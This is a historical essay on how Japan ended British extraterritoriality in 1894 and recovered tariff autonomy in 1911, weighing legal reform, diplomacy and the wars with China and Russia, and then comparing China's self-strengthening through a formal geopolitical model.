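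The disputes Hoare describes fit this account well. When cholera reached Kobe in 1879, Japan imposed a quarantine at Yokohama. The German minister ordered a German ship, the *Hesperia*, to ignore it, and a German warship escorted the *Hesperia* past the quarantine. Ulysses Grant, the former American president, reportedly said that Japan would have been justified in sinking the *Hesperia*. Two years later the Japanese foreign minister, Kaoru Inoue, told a British diplomat that his government would rather let Yokohama harbour silt up than allow foreigners to vet its laws.

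Japan and the treaty powers argued about hunting every winter for years before compromising in 1876. A foreigner who wanted to shoot birds took out a Japanese licence and signed a civil contract to obey the same conditions as Japanese hunters. If he broke them, the government could sue him but not prosecute him. The arrangement lasted until 1892 and led to only three lawsuits.

Britain gave way on the general principle because of a dispute over a newspaper. In January 1876 a British journalist named Black began publishing a newspaper in Japanese without the permission that Japan's press law required. In such disputes the Japanese government usually claimed that its law applied to Britons automatically, but this time it asked Parkes to act, and he made it an offence for Britons to publish newspapers in Japanese. Black demanded compensation, so the Foreign Office consulted the Law Officers,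 the British government's chief legal advisers.

They rejected Black's claim, and their reasoning also undermined Parkes's position. In their opinion, Britons in Japan had to obey Japanese laws, good or bad, unless a treaty specifically exempted them. Parkes kept arguing, but the Foreign Office did not change its view. From 1881, Britain reissued Japanese laws unchanged as British regulations whenever Japan asked, and the British courts in Japan enforced them.

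The concession of 1894 looks smaller given that Britain had already accepted that Japan could make laws for Britons. Britain still held the right to try and punish Britons who broke those laws. That right mattered to the accused, since a British judge might read a law differently from a Japanese one and would pass a different sentence. But the British courts no longer kept Japanese law from applying to British residents, as Parkes had wanted them to.

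Staying outside Japanese jurisdiction also left foreigners without some legal protections. Japan introduced laws on copyright, trade marks and patents, but refused to extend their protection to foreigners until foreigners were also subject to their penalties. One Yokohama lawyer pointed out in 1888 that a Japanese firm could register a foreign company's trade mark as its own. The foreign company would then be breaking Japanese law if it used its own mark in Japan. The 1894 treaty gave Britons the same patent and trade mark protection as Japanese people.

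Iokibe's emphasis on administration helps explain why the British courts had become less useful, but not why Britain waited thirteen years after 1881 to give them up.

### Whether legal reform was enough

The best-known explanation is that Japan built a legal system the West could accept. Kayaoglu (2007), in *The Extension of Westphalian Sovereignty*, compares Japan with China and finds that neither power nor culture explains when Western states kept or abolished their courts abroad. He argues that this depended mainly on whether the host country had established a state-run legal system.

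This view is persuasive because it fits the reason the powers gave for having the courts. It can also explain why Britain closed its courts in Japan 44 years before it gave up those in China.

Foreign residents of the ports were never satisfied, however. Hoare found them complaining that Japanese courts were too lenient with people who attacked foreigners and too harsh with foreigners' servants. They also objected to the lack of juries, and said that torture continued after 1879 or that the government could bring it back whenever it liked. Some of these complaints had a basis, but they also served people who wanted to keep the old system whatever Japan did. Britain would not have signed in 1894 if it had waited for the approval of British residents in the ports.

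Britain applied a looser standard. It signed while parts of the codes were still missing, and the five-year delay before the treaty took effect gave Japan time to finish them. Legal reform seems to have been necessary, since a British government would have struggled to defend sending its citizens to courts that used torture. But the new legal system took a quarter of a century to develop, and British officials could have judged it good enough several years earlier or later.

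Japan's demands also grew as its institutions improved. In the volume by Cortazzi and colleagues, Hoare describes how Japan first asked for only limited jurisdiction over foreigners, then offered to have foreign judges sit in cases involving foreigners, and by 1890 would accept no foreign judges at all. Ernest Satow, who became British minister in 1895, agreed with a Catholic missionary who told him that the powers would have done better to accept Japan's proposals of 1882. By waiting, the powers had kept their courts longer but lost the safeguards Japan had once offered.

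### How united the powers were

Kayaoglu's explanation focuses on what Japan did at home. Hoare also looks at the powers, and thinks their united front broke up from the 1880s as each saw chances for more trade or influence. British official papers only partly support this view.

Hoare's case starts with the interior, where Japan would let foreigners trade only if they accepted Japanese courts. Extraterritoriality was therefore losing British merchants business, and some British diplomats came to see it that way. In October 1886 Sir Francis Plunkett, Parkes's successor, told the Yokohama Chamber of Commerce that "blind adherence to the old ways" was undermining commercial opportunities. Missionaries also wanted to live outside the ports, and many who taught in Japanese schools were already under Japanese jurisdiction in practice.

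The powers had also disagreed about Japanese regulations. In the 1870s the American minister made Japan's health rules binding on Americans, while the other powers' ministers refused to do the same for their own citizens. Britain adopted the American position because of its Law Officers' opinion of 1876.

In 1889 the United States, Germany and Russia broke ranks with Britain and each signed a separate treaty with Japan. The treaties never took effect, because a plan to put foreign judges in Japan's highest court caused an outcry among the Japanese. The three treaties did not force Britain to follow, and its refusal mattered more than any other because it had the most trade and the most elaborate system of courts.

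Merchants in the ports tried to keep it that way. In September 1890 they held a large protest meeting in Yokohama. One of the organisers, J. F. Lowder, was a legal adviser to the Japanese government who had hoped to become a judge under an earlier version of the plan. The big trading companies stayed away, and the movement petered out. Britain negotiated the 1894 treaty without consulting the merchants or telling them what was happening.

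Britain also had a reason to refuse a separate deal even when it could gain from one. Its officials worried that beginning to dismantle the system in Japan would endanger much larger British interests in China. When the Foreign Office discussed whether to negotiate in early 1894, the arguments that Suzuki quotes were about what Japan might do, not the danger that another power might sign first.

A government could tire of the old treaties and still not want to be the first to give them up. Hoare seems right that unity was weakening, but the British papers provide little evidence that competition with other powers made Britain sign.

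Japan arranged the final talks so that it did not need a joint decision by the Western powers. It gave its draft to Britain before any other Western country, in July 1893. It waited until late May 1894, when the talks in London were going well, to tell its envoys in Washington, Paris, Berlin and St Petersburg to open negotiations. The five-year delay before the British treaty took effect gave the other countries time to sign before any courts closed.

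Rivalry among the powers is easier to see after Britain signed. Satow noted in 1895 that France wanted concessions for its products, and he later heard that Germany would not sign until it received an order for two warships. In 1896 Germany obtained immediate protection for its patents and trade marks, which other countries were due to get only when extraterritoriality ended. Japan refused to extend this protection to the other powers under their most-favoured-nation clauses, and they soon made similar agreements because they feared that German companies would gain an advantage. By then Japan was using this rivalry quite skilfully, but that cannot have caused Britain's earlier decision.

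### Why the Foreign Office negotiated in 1894

Relations between Britain and Japan worsened before the final talks. In November 1892 the Japanese warship *Chishima* collided with the British steamer *Ravenna*. The British consular court at Yokohama held the steamer's owners responsible but rejected Japan's full claim for compensation. Japan appealed to the British court in Shanghai, which reversed the verdict and blamed the *Chishima*. The case gave Japanese people another reason to resent these courts, and opposition parties in the Diet criticized their government for failing to hold the British company to account. In November 1893 a mob attacked the British legation's chaplain, Archdeacon Alexander Shaw.

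Many of the government's critics did not want a new treaty. They disliked the prospect of foreigners living throughout the country and preferred to keep the old treaties and enforce their limits strictly. Strict enforcement would have been awkward for British residents, who had long ignored some of those limits. Foreigners could travel inland only with passports issued for purposes such as health or scientific research, and the Utah newspaper's account says that merchants and tourists often gave false reasons to get them. Others who wanted houses outside the settlements bought them in a Japanese friend's name. The government had generally tolerated these practices until then.

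The prime minister, Hirobumi Ito, and his foreign minister, Munemitsu Mutsu, had to use this anger without appearing to give in to it. British officials doubted whether they should put their citizens under Japanese courts while people were attacking foreigners, and Aoki warned from Europe that the government had to show it would not yield. The government arrested Shaw's attackers and, at the end of December 1893, dissolved the lower house, which was criticising treaty revision.

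On 12 January 1894 Maurice de Bunsen, who was in charge of the British legation in Tokyo, advised London to negotiate with the current Japanese government because it was "strong and friendly". He thought Britain should first wait for the result of an election in March. The next day Francis Bertie, an assistant undersecretary at the Foreign Office, wrote a memorandum supporting him, which Suzuki quotes at length.

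Bertie feared that if Britain refused to negotiate, Japan's government might encourage an anti-English movement. Party politics could then drive any Japanese government to declare that the treaty no longer applied, and Britain would lose its trading advantages. He doubted that Britain could do much about it, writing that "we are not locally in a position to enforce our existing Treaty rights". Japan's navy was nearly as strong as China's, its coastal defences were almost complete, and he described its army as well armed and well drilled. His superiors, including Lord Rosebery, then foreign secretary, agreed with him.

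This is the most direct evidence of why Britain agreed to a new treaty when it did. Japan had no military victory to point to, but its forces made the old treaty harder to enforce. In 1863 a British fleet could bombard Kagoshima to punish a single domain. By 1894 the same approach would have meant war with the whole country to keep courts that brought Britain few benefits. Japan could therefore be weaker than Britain and still be strong enough that the courts were not worth a war.

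Bertie's argument also depended on Japanese politics. Britain had a reason to hurry because the Japanese public might force an end to the old treaties and the cabinet could probably deliver a new one. If everyone in Japan had been content with the old treaties, Britain could have refused to change them at little risk. A new treaty might not have lasted if the government had been about to collapse.

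Still, the memorandum explains when Britain made the decision better than it explains why. Bertie wanted to negotiate, which gave him a reason to make refusal sound dangerous. According to Hoare, the powers had also been ready since 1886 to agree to end extraterritoriality eventually. Without Japan's legal and administrative changes over the previous twenty years, the same threats might have led Britain to send more ships.

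Bertie added that Britain, Japan and China all wanted to keep Russia out of Korea. Two weeks after the treaty was signed, Rosebery, by then prime minister, wrote a note opposing the use of force to stop Japan's war with China. He said force would alienate a power that was "a bulwark against Russia". Some historians have concluded that Britain was already looking for a partner, and a government worried about Russia would have had reason to avoid a long quarrel with Japan over consular courts.

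China, however, had the same interest in resisting Russia. Suzuki shows that British ministers still regarded China as the most influential country in the region, yet Britain kept its courts in China. Fear of Russia may have made a concession to Japan more attractive, but it does not explain why only Japan received one.

The election on 1 March went well enough for the negotiations to continue. The parties opposed to treaty revision failed to win a majority, and the Jiyuto, which supported the government on the treaty, was the largest party, with 120 of the 300 seats. But at the end of May the lower house passed a vote of no confidence. The government dissolved the house again, and ministers in Tokyo now badly needed a success.

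Japan nearly lost the treaty at the last moment. When Aoki went to the Foreign Office on 14 July to sign, officials told him of a report from Korea that the Japanese minister there had asked the Korean government to dismiss a British naval adviser, Lieutenant Callwell. If the report was true, Britain would not sign. Mutsu immediately telegraphed a denial, the British accepted it, and Aoki and Kimberley signed on 16 July.

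## Japan's two wars and the return of tariff autonomy

The treaty with Britain came before Japan's victory over China and may have helped to cause the war. Paine, in *The Impact of the Sino-Japanese War (1894–5) on Russian Foreign Policy*, argues that Japan could not risk fighting abroad while it was still negotiating for legal equality. Once Britain had signed, Japan had a reason to hurry, because Russia had announced in 1891 that it would build a railway across Siberia, which would let it send troops to the Pacific. Japanese leaders expected Russia to push the weak Chinese government out of Korea and then keep Japan out too. Sergei Witte, the Russian finance minister behind the railway, told his colleagues in April 1895 that Japan had gone to war because of it. Witte had reason to exaggerate his project's importance, but the timing is consistent with his claim.

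Military victory might still explain why Japan recovered its tariff autonomy, since it did so only in 1911, after beating both China and Russia.

### The war with China

Japan mobilised about 100,000 soldiers at the start of the war. China had over a million, but Skřivan and Skřivan estimate in *Great Powers and the Sino-Japanese War 1894–1895* that only about a tenth of them were fit for modern warfare. At Pyongyang in mid-September 1894, 2,000 Chinese and 102 Japanese soldiers died.

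On 17 September, a day after that battle ended, the two fleets met near the mouth of the Yalu River, on the border between Korea and China. Historians disagree about how many ships fought, but two of the later counts give each side ten or twelve. China had two battleships that no Japanese ship could match, but it had added nothing to its navy since 1888, and the Japanese crews worked faster and in better order. The fighting lasted a little over four hours. China lost 600 sailors and four cruisers, one sunk and three run aground. Japan lost 239 sailors, and its flagship was badly damaged. From then on Japanese troopships crossed the Yellow Sea unopposed.

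China had spent sixteen years building up its naval base at Port Arthur, at the tip of the Liaodong peninsula. The base had the only docks in northern China that could repair a battleship. The Japanese army took Port Arthur in 19 hours on 20 and 21 November, and over the next few days its soldiers massacred about 2,000 prisoners and civilians. Western newspapers reported the killings, damaging the reputation for civilised government that Japan had built over twenty years.

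Japan's leaders worried about the treaty powers throughout the war. Aritomo Yamagata, who commanded one of Japan's armies, wanted to march on Beijing. The prime minister, Hirobumi Ito, removed him in December, officially because of his health. Ito's government feared that if Beijing fell, the Chinese dynasty would collapse and the powers would intervene.

China made peace at Shimonoseki on 17 April 1895. It recognised Korea's independence, gave up Taiwan, the Penghu Islands and the Liaodong peninsula, and promised to pay 200 million taels of silver. Japan also obtained most-favoured-nation rights in China but refused to grant them in return, though it had objected to the same kind of one-sided clause in its own treaties for almost forty years.

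### Three powers take back Liaodong

Six days after the peace treaty, the Russian, French and German envoys in Tokyo gave Japan what they called friendly advice to return Liaodong to China. They said holding the peninsula would threaten Beijing and make Korea's independence meaningless. Russia also wanted an ice-free port for its railway.

Japan had just destroyed the strongest navy in East Asia, and Russia alone might not have been able to make it return the peninsula. The Spectator's *Russia and Japan*, published in May 1895, judged that the Russian fleet could not be sure of beating the Japanese one. But Germany offered to help at sea, mostly to please Russia, and France followed so that Germany would not get all the credit. Together the three powers had far greater reserves than Japan. Japan had no ally, and the British foreign secretary, Lord Kimberley, made clear that Britain would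 stay neutral. The Japanese government decided on 29 April to give way. China paid another 30 million taels to get the peninsula back, bringing the total to 230 million, or about £38 million.

Some Japanese officials had not expected this. Two weeks earlier, Shuzo Aoki, who had signed the British treaty, told a British diplomat in Berlin that Japan had nothing to fear from Russia. The foreign minister, Munemitsu Mutsu, had expected some intervention but asked for Liaodong anyway. The Japan Society's *Triple Intervention* excerpts his memoirs, in which he explains that the public was "delirious with victory" and might have made it impossible to carry out a treaty that left out the peninsula. Mutsu was defending his own record, but his account is believable because he had watched public anger wreck earlier treaty negotiations.

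The victory had shown that Japan was stronger than China, but not that it could hold out against three European powers, which took away its main conquest on the mainland without fighting. A state that wins a war is safer from opponents like the one it beat, but still exposed to a stronger opponent or a coalition.

Japan's safety also depended on rivalry keeping the powers from acting together. In October 1894 Britain asked France, Germany, Russia, the United States and Italy to join it in ending the war, and only Italy was willing. By April 1895 Britain saw little threat to its trade and refused to act, but three of the others intervened without it. By the end of 1897 Russia had moved into Port Arthur itself.

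### The indemnity and the British alliance

Japan spent much of the indemnity from China on a major armaments programme, which Paine notes became an arms race because Russia was also trying to strengthen its position in the region. Japan ordered new battleships from British yards. Another part of the indemnity provided the reserves that let Japan adopt the gold standard in 1897, under which the government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed amount of gold.

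Japan still needed an ally to prevent a repeat of 1895, and on 30 January 1902 it signed an alliance with Britain. Each country agreed to stay neutral if the other went to war with a single power in East Asia, and to fight alongside it if a second power joined the enemy. Russia could still go to war with Japan on its own, but France or Germany could not help Russia without also fighting the British navy.

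Paine attributes the alliance to the rising cost of defending the British Empire and to the reputation for strength that Japan had gained in its war with China. The alliance was the only long-term one Britain made between 1815 and 1914. The war was probably not enough by itself, as the alliance came seven years later. Ayako Hotta-Lister, in the volume by Cortazzi and colleagues, also credits Japan's performance in 1900, when its troops helped the Western powers put down the Boxer Rising, an anti-foreign revolt in China.

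Beating China had made Japan worth considering as an ally, but Arthur Balfour, a member of the British cabinet who became prime minister later in 1902, had opposed the alliance. He did not think it would help to defend India, and he would have preferred an alliance with Germany. According to *A Matter of Imperial Defence* (Sugawara, 2014), Balfour changed his mind during Japan's war with Russia, which made him more worried about India. In 1905 he led the effort to extend the alliance to cover India, hoping to use Japanese troops there.

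### The war with Russia

Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur in February 1904. Its commanders knew they could not win a long war against a much larger country, so they planned for one that would last about a year. The navy would destroy Russia's Pacific fleet, and the army would strike at Liaoyang, in Manchuria, before Russia could gather its forces. Japan won at Liaoyang, but the Russian army retreated in good order and the war went on.

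Port Arthur was much harder to take than it had been ten years earlier. The Russian garrison held out until January 1905, and Japan suffered nearly 60,000 dead and wounded in the siege. At Mukden, in February and March, about 270,000 Japanese soldiers fought some 330,000 Russians for nearly three weeks. Japan lost about 70,000 men. The Russians lost about 90,000, including prisoners, and retreated again. Russia could bring in replacements by railway more easily than Japan could replace trained officers and men.

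The naval war was more one-sided. Russia sent its Baltic fleet on a seven-month voyage halfway round the world, and the Japanese navy met it in the Tsushima Strait, between Korea and Japan, on 27 May 1905. By the next day Japan had sunk or captured all eight of the fleet's battleships. About 5,000 Russian sailors died, compared with 117 Japanese.

Japan had now beaten a European great power, but with a lot of foreign help. It had begun the war with six modern battleships, all built in Britain. Mines sank two of them on one day in May 1904, and Japan could not build replacements in time. Japan's alliance with Britain also discouraged France, Russia's ally, from joining the war.

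### Paying for the war

Japan borrowed nearly half the cost of the war abroad. In February 1904 the government sent Korekiyo Takahashi, a central banker who had learned English from American missionaries, to sell its bonds. Smethurst uses Takahashi's diary to trace his progress in *Takahashi Korekiyo, the Rothschilds and the Russo-Japanese War, 1904–1907*. Bankers in New York were unresponsive. In London he put together a group of banks. Jacob Schiff, senior partner of the New York bank Kuhn, Loeb, then agreed to take half of the first issue.

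Schiff wanted to help Russia's Jews, whom the tsar's government persecuted. The Rothschilds, the best-known Jewish bankers in Europe, stayed out because they feared that Russia would take revenge on its Jews. So Japan's war finance depended partly on how bankers thought a loan would affect Jews in Russia.

The early loans were expensive. In May 1904 Japan sold £10 million of seven-year bonds at 6 per cent interest, but received only £90 for every £100 it would have to repay. The real cost of such a loan is the rate r that solves

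90 = 6/(1 + r) + 6/(1 + r)² + … + 6/(1 + r)⁷ + 100/(1 + r)⁷

where each term is a future payment, reduced because it comes later. With yearly interest payments, r is about 7.9 per cent. For the next £12 million, issued that autumn, Japan received only £86.50 per £100, which raised the rate to about 8.7 per cent. Japan had won at Liaoyang in between, so a victory did not automatically make borrowing cheaper.

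Japan also had to pledge its customs duties as security for the first loan, although its treaties still limited what it could charge on many imports.

Two more issues in 1905 brought the total to £82 million. They paid 4½ per cent, according to Toshio Suzuki (1991), in *Foreign Government Loan Issues on the London Capital Market, 1870–1913*. Before any refinancing, the four wartime loans therefore cost about £4 million a year in interest:

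(£22 million × 0.06) + (£60 million × 0.045) = £4.02 million

Russia and Japan began peace talks in August 1905 at Portsmouth, New Hampshire, with President Theodore Roosevelt as mediator. Japan gained control of Port Arthur, the southern part of Russia's railway in Manchuria and half the island of Sakhalin, but Russia refused to pay an indemnity. As soon as the two sides had agreed terms, Tokyo cabled Takahashi that it would need to issue another £20 million to £30 million in bonds.

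Lawyers, Guns & Money's *War and the Finance Domain* (2021) attributes Japan's concessions to its finances, but seems to overstate the problem in saying that Japan's sources of loans had dried up before the conference and that it risked default. Investors in London, New York and Germany had bought a new issue of Japanese bonds in July, only weeks before the conference, and £25 million more went on sale in November. But they might well have refused to fund another year of fighting, and Japan could not be sure of finding the money elsewhere. Because Japan needed foreign loans to keep its army in the field, it was in a poor position to hold out for an indemnity.

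### How the 1894 treaty let Japan out

Serious talk of recovering tariff autonomy began almost immediately after the war, when Japan had large debts and a trade deficit with Britain.

The 1894 treaty had already loosened the old 5 per cent limit. Japan could set its own duties on many goods, but an attached list fixed the rates on the most important British exports, and Japan could not raise them without Britain's consent. The text printed by "The World and Japan" Database lists duties of 5 per cent on steel rails, 8 per cent on cotton yarn and 10 per cent on cotton and woollen cloth. France and Germany had their own special low rates.

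Japan could escape these limits because the treaty was set to run for twelve years from the day it took effect, and after eleven years either side could give twelve months' notice to end it. According to UK Parliament's *Treaty of Commerce and Navigation between Great Britain and Japan*, the treaty came into force on 17 July 1899, Japan gave notice on 17 July 1910, and the treaty ended a year later.

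The 1858 treaty had only let Japan ask for changes, which Britain could refuse indefinitely. The new treaty let Japan withdraw, and it permanently cancelled the old treaties, so British merchants could not fall back on the 5 per cent tariff once the new treaty ended.

Leaving the treaty still worried some of Japan's elder statesmen. If Japan gave notice and failed to agree on a replacement within the year, British goods would face whatever duties Japan chose, and Britain might respond by ending the alliance.

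### Komura's bargain

Jutaro Komura, who returned as foreign minister in August 1908, saw tariff autonomy as the unfinished half of Mutsu's work. He also knew that public opinion could wreck a negotiation. He is believed to have leaked the plan for foreign judges to a Japanese newspaper in 1889, while he was a foreign ministry official. The leak helped set off the outcry that ended the plan.

Komura set up a committee in October 1908 to study Japan's trade with each country and prepare a new tariff. It planned to give notice to thirteen countries in the summer of 1910. As in 1894, Japan intended to negotiate with Britain abroad, away from protests at home, and expected the other countries to follow once Britain signed. Hotta-Lister sets out the steps in detail.

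In February 1909 Komura announced the new policy in the Diet. By his calculations, duties on British goods would have to rise to three or even five times their old level. Textile and machinery manufacturers complained to the British government that this would destroy their trade. The Diet voted for much lower duties in March 1910, but the House of Commons debated the tariff in April and critics still called it prohibitive. Japan's victory over Russia did not help its case, because many people in Britain resented Japan for keeping foreign trade out of Manchuria.

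On principle, Komura also wanted Japan to lower its duties only in exchange for concessions, because a one-sided reduction would look like another unequal treaty. But Britain practised free trade and already let in most Japanese goods without duty, so it had almost no tariffs to lower in return.

Takaaki Kato, Japan's ambassador in London, thought Komura was being too hard on an ally. He wrote in August 1910 that the dispute might bring down the Liberal government, and that the Conservatives would then introduce tariffs of their own. He also warned that opponents of the Japanese tariff wanted to let the alliance expire in 1915.

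In November Komura found a way round the problem, which was for Britain to promise to keep letting in the main Japanese exports, such as silk and lacquerware, free of duty. In return Japan would cut its duties on British cotton, woollens and iron. Both sides would formally have made a concession, though Britain would not have to change anything. When British officials hesitated, Komura pointed out that Britain had made similar promises before, to Greece over raisins and to Belgium in 1898.

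Japan then refused to discuss rates until Britain accepted the principle, while Britain wanted to see the rates first. In mid-December Sir Hubert Smith, a senior official at the Board of Trade, accepted the formula. The two sides also agreed that a year after signing, either country could revise or cancel the tariff terms on six to twelve months' notice. This mattered more to Japan than the rates did, because it could later take back its concessions.

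Komura asked the British to keep the reduced rates secret for a while, in case other countries demanded the same. Britain and Japan signed on 3 April 1911, and the new treaty took effect on 17 July, the day after the old one expired. The United States had signed its own treaty with Japan in February, so Britain was not the first to agree this time.

Komura became more flexible between the summer and November of 1910, and Hotta-Lister thinks the alliance was a major reason. In September Britain told Japan that it might sign an arbitration treaty with the United States, so that it would not have to fight the Americans on Japan's behalf. The foreign editor of *The Times* and the British ambassador in Tokyo, Claude MacDonald, warned the Japanese that the tariff was endangering the alliance. MacDonald later wrote that uncertainty about the alliance's renewal would be "a useful lever". In January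 1911, with the tariff almost settled, Komura proposed extending the alliance by ten years, and the two governments renewed it on 13 July.

Japan also wanted more loans. The central government, several cities and the South Manchurian Railway all hoped to borrow in London, so it would have been unwise to offend Britain. Hotta-Lister presents this as a likely motive rather than a documented one. By Suzuki's figures, Japan accounted for more than a fifth of all the foreign government loans issued in London between 1900 and 1913.

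Japanese newspapers complained that Britain had conceded almost nothing. They had a point about the rates, and Japan did not change its duties on British goods until 1918, but it was now keeping them low by choice. A few remnants of the old treaties lasted longer. Portugal did not agree to a revised treaty until 1932, and Japan and Britain did not settle the question of foreigners' perpetual leases in the former treaty ports until 1937.

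### How much the wars mattered

Britain and Japan exchanged ratifications of a new treaty on 25 August 1894, three weeks before the battles of Pyongyang and the Yalu. Britain was then bound to close its courts in Japan and to let Japan end the tariff terms after twelve years. Skřivan and Skřivan list the end of the unequal treaties among the results of Japan's victory over China, but at least for Britain, the commitment came before that victory. Japan's victory over Russia did not free it from the tariff terms early either. Japan waited another six years and then granted Britain lower duties in exchange for its agreement.

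The wars do not seem to have speeded up what legal reform and diplomacy had begun. The British courts closed after five years and the treaty tariff ended after another twelve, the earliest dates the 1894 treaty allowed. It is more plausible that the wars protected this progress. Most of the other powers had still to sign when the war with China began, and they did so between 1894 and 1897. They might have held out longer if Japan had lost that war, and if Japan had lost to Russia, it might not have dared to give notice in 1910. Hotta-Lister believes that by then Japan had become too strong for the powers to ignore. No evidence can settle what would have happened after a defeat, but it is easy to imagine Britain asking a weaker Japan for much more.

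The wars most clearly affected Japan's standing as an ally and a borrower. In *Institutions, Reforms, and Country Risk*, Sussman and Yafeh (1998) studied the risk premium, the extra interest investors demand because a government might not repay, on Japanese government bonds traded in London between 1870 and 1914. Japan's new central bank and constitution did not immediately change the premium. Adopting the gold standard reduced it, and the British alliance and the victory over Russia let Japan borrow much more.

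Sussman and Yafeh attributed a fall of about two percentage points in the premium to the gold standard, but *Why did Countries Adopt the Gold Standard?* later retested this finding with more complete records of Japanese debt and proposed a different interpretation. The change after the war with Russia is easier to see. In March 1907 Takahashi sold £23 million of bonds at 5 per cent, at almost full face value and without security. Lord Rothschild now said he had always had faith in Japan, but Smethurst points out that he had started lending only after the peace.

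Investors and diplomats evidently wanted different things. British officials had needed to see legal reform, while bondholders largely ignored the constitution but responded to an alliance and a victory. Japan needed to satisfy both, because it wanted to regain its sovereignty and to borrow enough to be a great power.

Japan's higher rank helped it in the tariff negotiations, because Britain had more reason to avoid a quarrel with a useful ally, but Japan also had more to lose. Without an alliance to renew or loans to raise, Komura could have let the old treaty expire and set whatever tariff he liked on British cloth.

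## China's self-strengthening and the defeat of 1895

China could buy the same technology as Japan and started doing so earlier, but it still lost a war to Japan in 1895. European yards sold it warships, foreign engineers worked in its arsenals, and the same treaty powers competed for its trade. In 1861, seven years before the Meiji Restoration, officials of the ruling Qing dynasty began buying and copying Western arms in a programme called self-strengthening. China had just lost its second war with Britain in twenty years, this time with France on the British side, and the Taiping Rebellion was still under way in the south.

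China is therefore a useful control case for the idea that a follower can catch up if it can imitate the leader's technology. The comparison with Japan is imperfect because China was far larger and had to put down an enormous rebellion first, and both differences appear in the explanations of why China failed.

### Arsenals and shipyards

In 1865 Li Hongzhang, the governor of Jiangsu province, bought an American machine shop and shipyard in Shanghai and turned them into the Jiangnan Arsenal. According to *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms* (Elman 2004), the arsenal built eleven ships between 1868 and 1876, ten of them warships, and made all their engines. It had also produced 4,200 Remington rifles by the end of 1873, but they cost more than imported ones and were not as good.

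Zuo Zongtang, another powerful provincial official, founded a navy yard at Fuzhou, on the southeast coast, in 1866. French engineers ran it, and at its peak it employed 3,000 people. China spent more on this yard than Japan spent on its main dockyard, at Yokosuka.

| | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Early spending on a dockyard | Fuzhou: 5.35 million taels in six and a half years | Yokosuka: about 2.6 million taels in four years |
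| Largest wooden warships from the leading yard | Jiangnan, 1872: 1,800 horsepower, 26 guns | Yokosuka, 1887–88: 1,622 horsepower, 12 guns |
| First iron-hulled warships | Five before 1875 | After 1887 |
| Larger warships in 1894 | About 65, in four fleets | 32, in one fleet |
| Torpedo boats in 1894 | 43 | 23 |

The table makes China look stronger than it was. Fuzhou's ships were mostly wooden, while European navies already had ironclads. Fuzhou and Jiangnan also fell behind on engines, and then European yards switched to steel. China's iron and coal were far inland, and imported steel was too expensive. Jiangnan finished its first steel gunboat in 1885 and then gave up building warships. Four years later French engineers arrived at Yokosuka and designed a warship that was faster and more powerful than Jiangnan's.

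Fuzhou's finances made it hard to keep up. Its foreign staff had cost 12,000 taels a month, more than the wages of all 2,000 Chinese workmen. The foreigners left in 1874, and the yard began sending its own graduates to Europe, starting with 26 in 1877. But its budget made no allowance for inflation or new machinery. Fuzhou was supposed to receive 600,000 taels a year from the local customs, and by the 1890s it received less than half.

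### Translations that Japan bought

Jiangnan also had a translation department, where the English missionary John Fryer worked with Chinese scholars. By mid-1879 it had published 98 works, mostly on subjects such as mathematics, manufacturing and war, and sold 31,111 copies. A book on German Krupp guns sold 904 copies in eight years.

Ambitious young men had little reason to read such books. The best careers were in government, and candidates for office sat examinations on classical texts. Even students at the arsenal's school practised examination essays. A proposal for a special examination in mathematics met opposition in the 1870s.

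Japan showed more interest in the arsenal's translations. The diplomat Sakimitsu Yanagihara bought twelve titles in 1872, and his government kept buying them until 1877. Japanese scholars replaced their Dutch-derived word for chemistry with the Chinese one. Elman thinks the translations may have had more influence in Japan than in China. Translation may have been necessary for Japan's industrial growth, as Juhász and colleagues argue, but it did little for China, where learning engineering was a poor way to advance a career.

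### One strong fleet out of four

Li Hongzhang later took charge of northern China's coastal defence and built up the northern fleet. Its main strength was two German-built battleships, more advanced than anything Japan had when China ordered them. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* repeats a claim that the northern fleet alone was larger than the United States Navy. In 1886 four of the northern fleet's warships called at Nagasaki, partly to impress the Japanese, and their crews fought the local police. The sailors claimed extraterritoriality, which China then held in Japan.

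But China had no national navy. Separate fleets served the north, Shanghai, Fuzhou and Guangdong, and their commanders did not reliably help each other. In August 1884, during a conflict over Vietnam, French warships sailed upriver to Fuzhou. The river forts did not fire on them because neither country had declared war. The French then destroyed most of the Fuzhou fleet in about fifteen minutes, sinking nine of its eleven ships, according to The China Project's *China’s ‘southern disaster’* (2023). Li had sent only two ships to help and then withdrew them, saying he needed them against a Japanese threat in Korea.

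Ten years later the southern officers mostly kept their ships out of Li's war with Japan, an act Elman describes as revenge. China had twice as many ships as Japan, but the northern fleet, fighting mostly alone, was only about equal to the Japanese navy.

### A model of why size mattered

Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia’s little divergence*, doubt that attitudes were the main difference between China and Japan. An older explanation is that Chinese officials were too attached to tradition to want real change, but ordinary Japanese people also resisted reform. In the 1870s some Japanese peasants rioted over a rumour that the government was sending their blood along the telegraph lines for foreigners to drink. The government crushed the riots and continued its reforms. In China, unrest helped to end the country's first working railway, a 14.5-kilometre line at Wusong,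 near Shanghai, which was torn up in 1877. Japan was well ahead in railways by 1894.

Before 1850, a single bureaucracy governed China, while Japan had more than 260 largely self-governing domains. Koyama and colleagues try to explain why, under Western pressure, Japan unified while power in China drifted to the provinces.

The model treats a country as a line of length χ, with each unit of length producing taxable income y. A foreign threat of size Λ at one end loses α of its force per unit of distance inland. The government builds strength M at a base of its choice, and this strength fades by β per unit of distance from the base. Building it costs m₀ + θM², so the cost rises faster than the strength. If an unprotected stretch is longer than δ, the people there revolt and the government falls.

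Suppose threats appear at both ends. A single government has to place its base somewhere in the middle and make it strong enough to reach both borders:

M = (Λ₁ + Λ₂)/2 + βχ/2 − (α + β)δ

If two governments split the country, each puts its base near its own border and needs only

M = Λ − αδ

Only the first formula includes the length of the country, χ. A single government therefore needs great strength in a long country, which is very expensive because M is squared. In a short country, distance matters little, and a single government saves money because it pays the fixed cost m₀ only once.

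In the paper's example, China has length 18, for its eighteen main provinces, and Japan has length 2, for its two most important regions. The other values are y = 10, m₀ = 10, θ = 0.1, α = 4, β = 8 and δ = 0.4. China already faces a threat of 20 from the north. At first it can easily afford a single government, which needs a strength of 18.4 and spends 44 out of an income of 180. Then a threat of 5 appears on China's coast and at both ends of Japan. A united Japan needs a strength, M, of 5 + 8 − 4.8 = 8.2, which costs 10 + 0.1 × 8.2², or 16.7.

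| | Strength needed | Tax income | Cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, one government | 8.2 | 20 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
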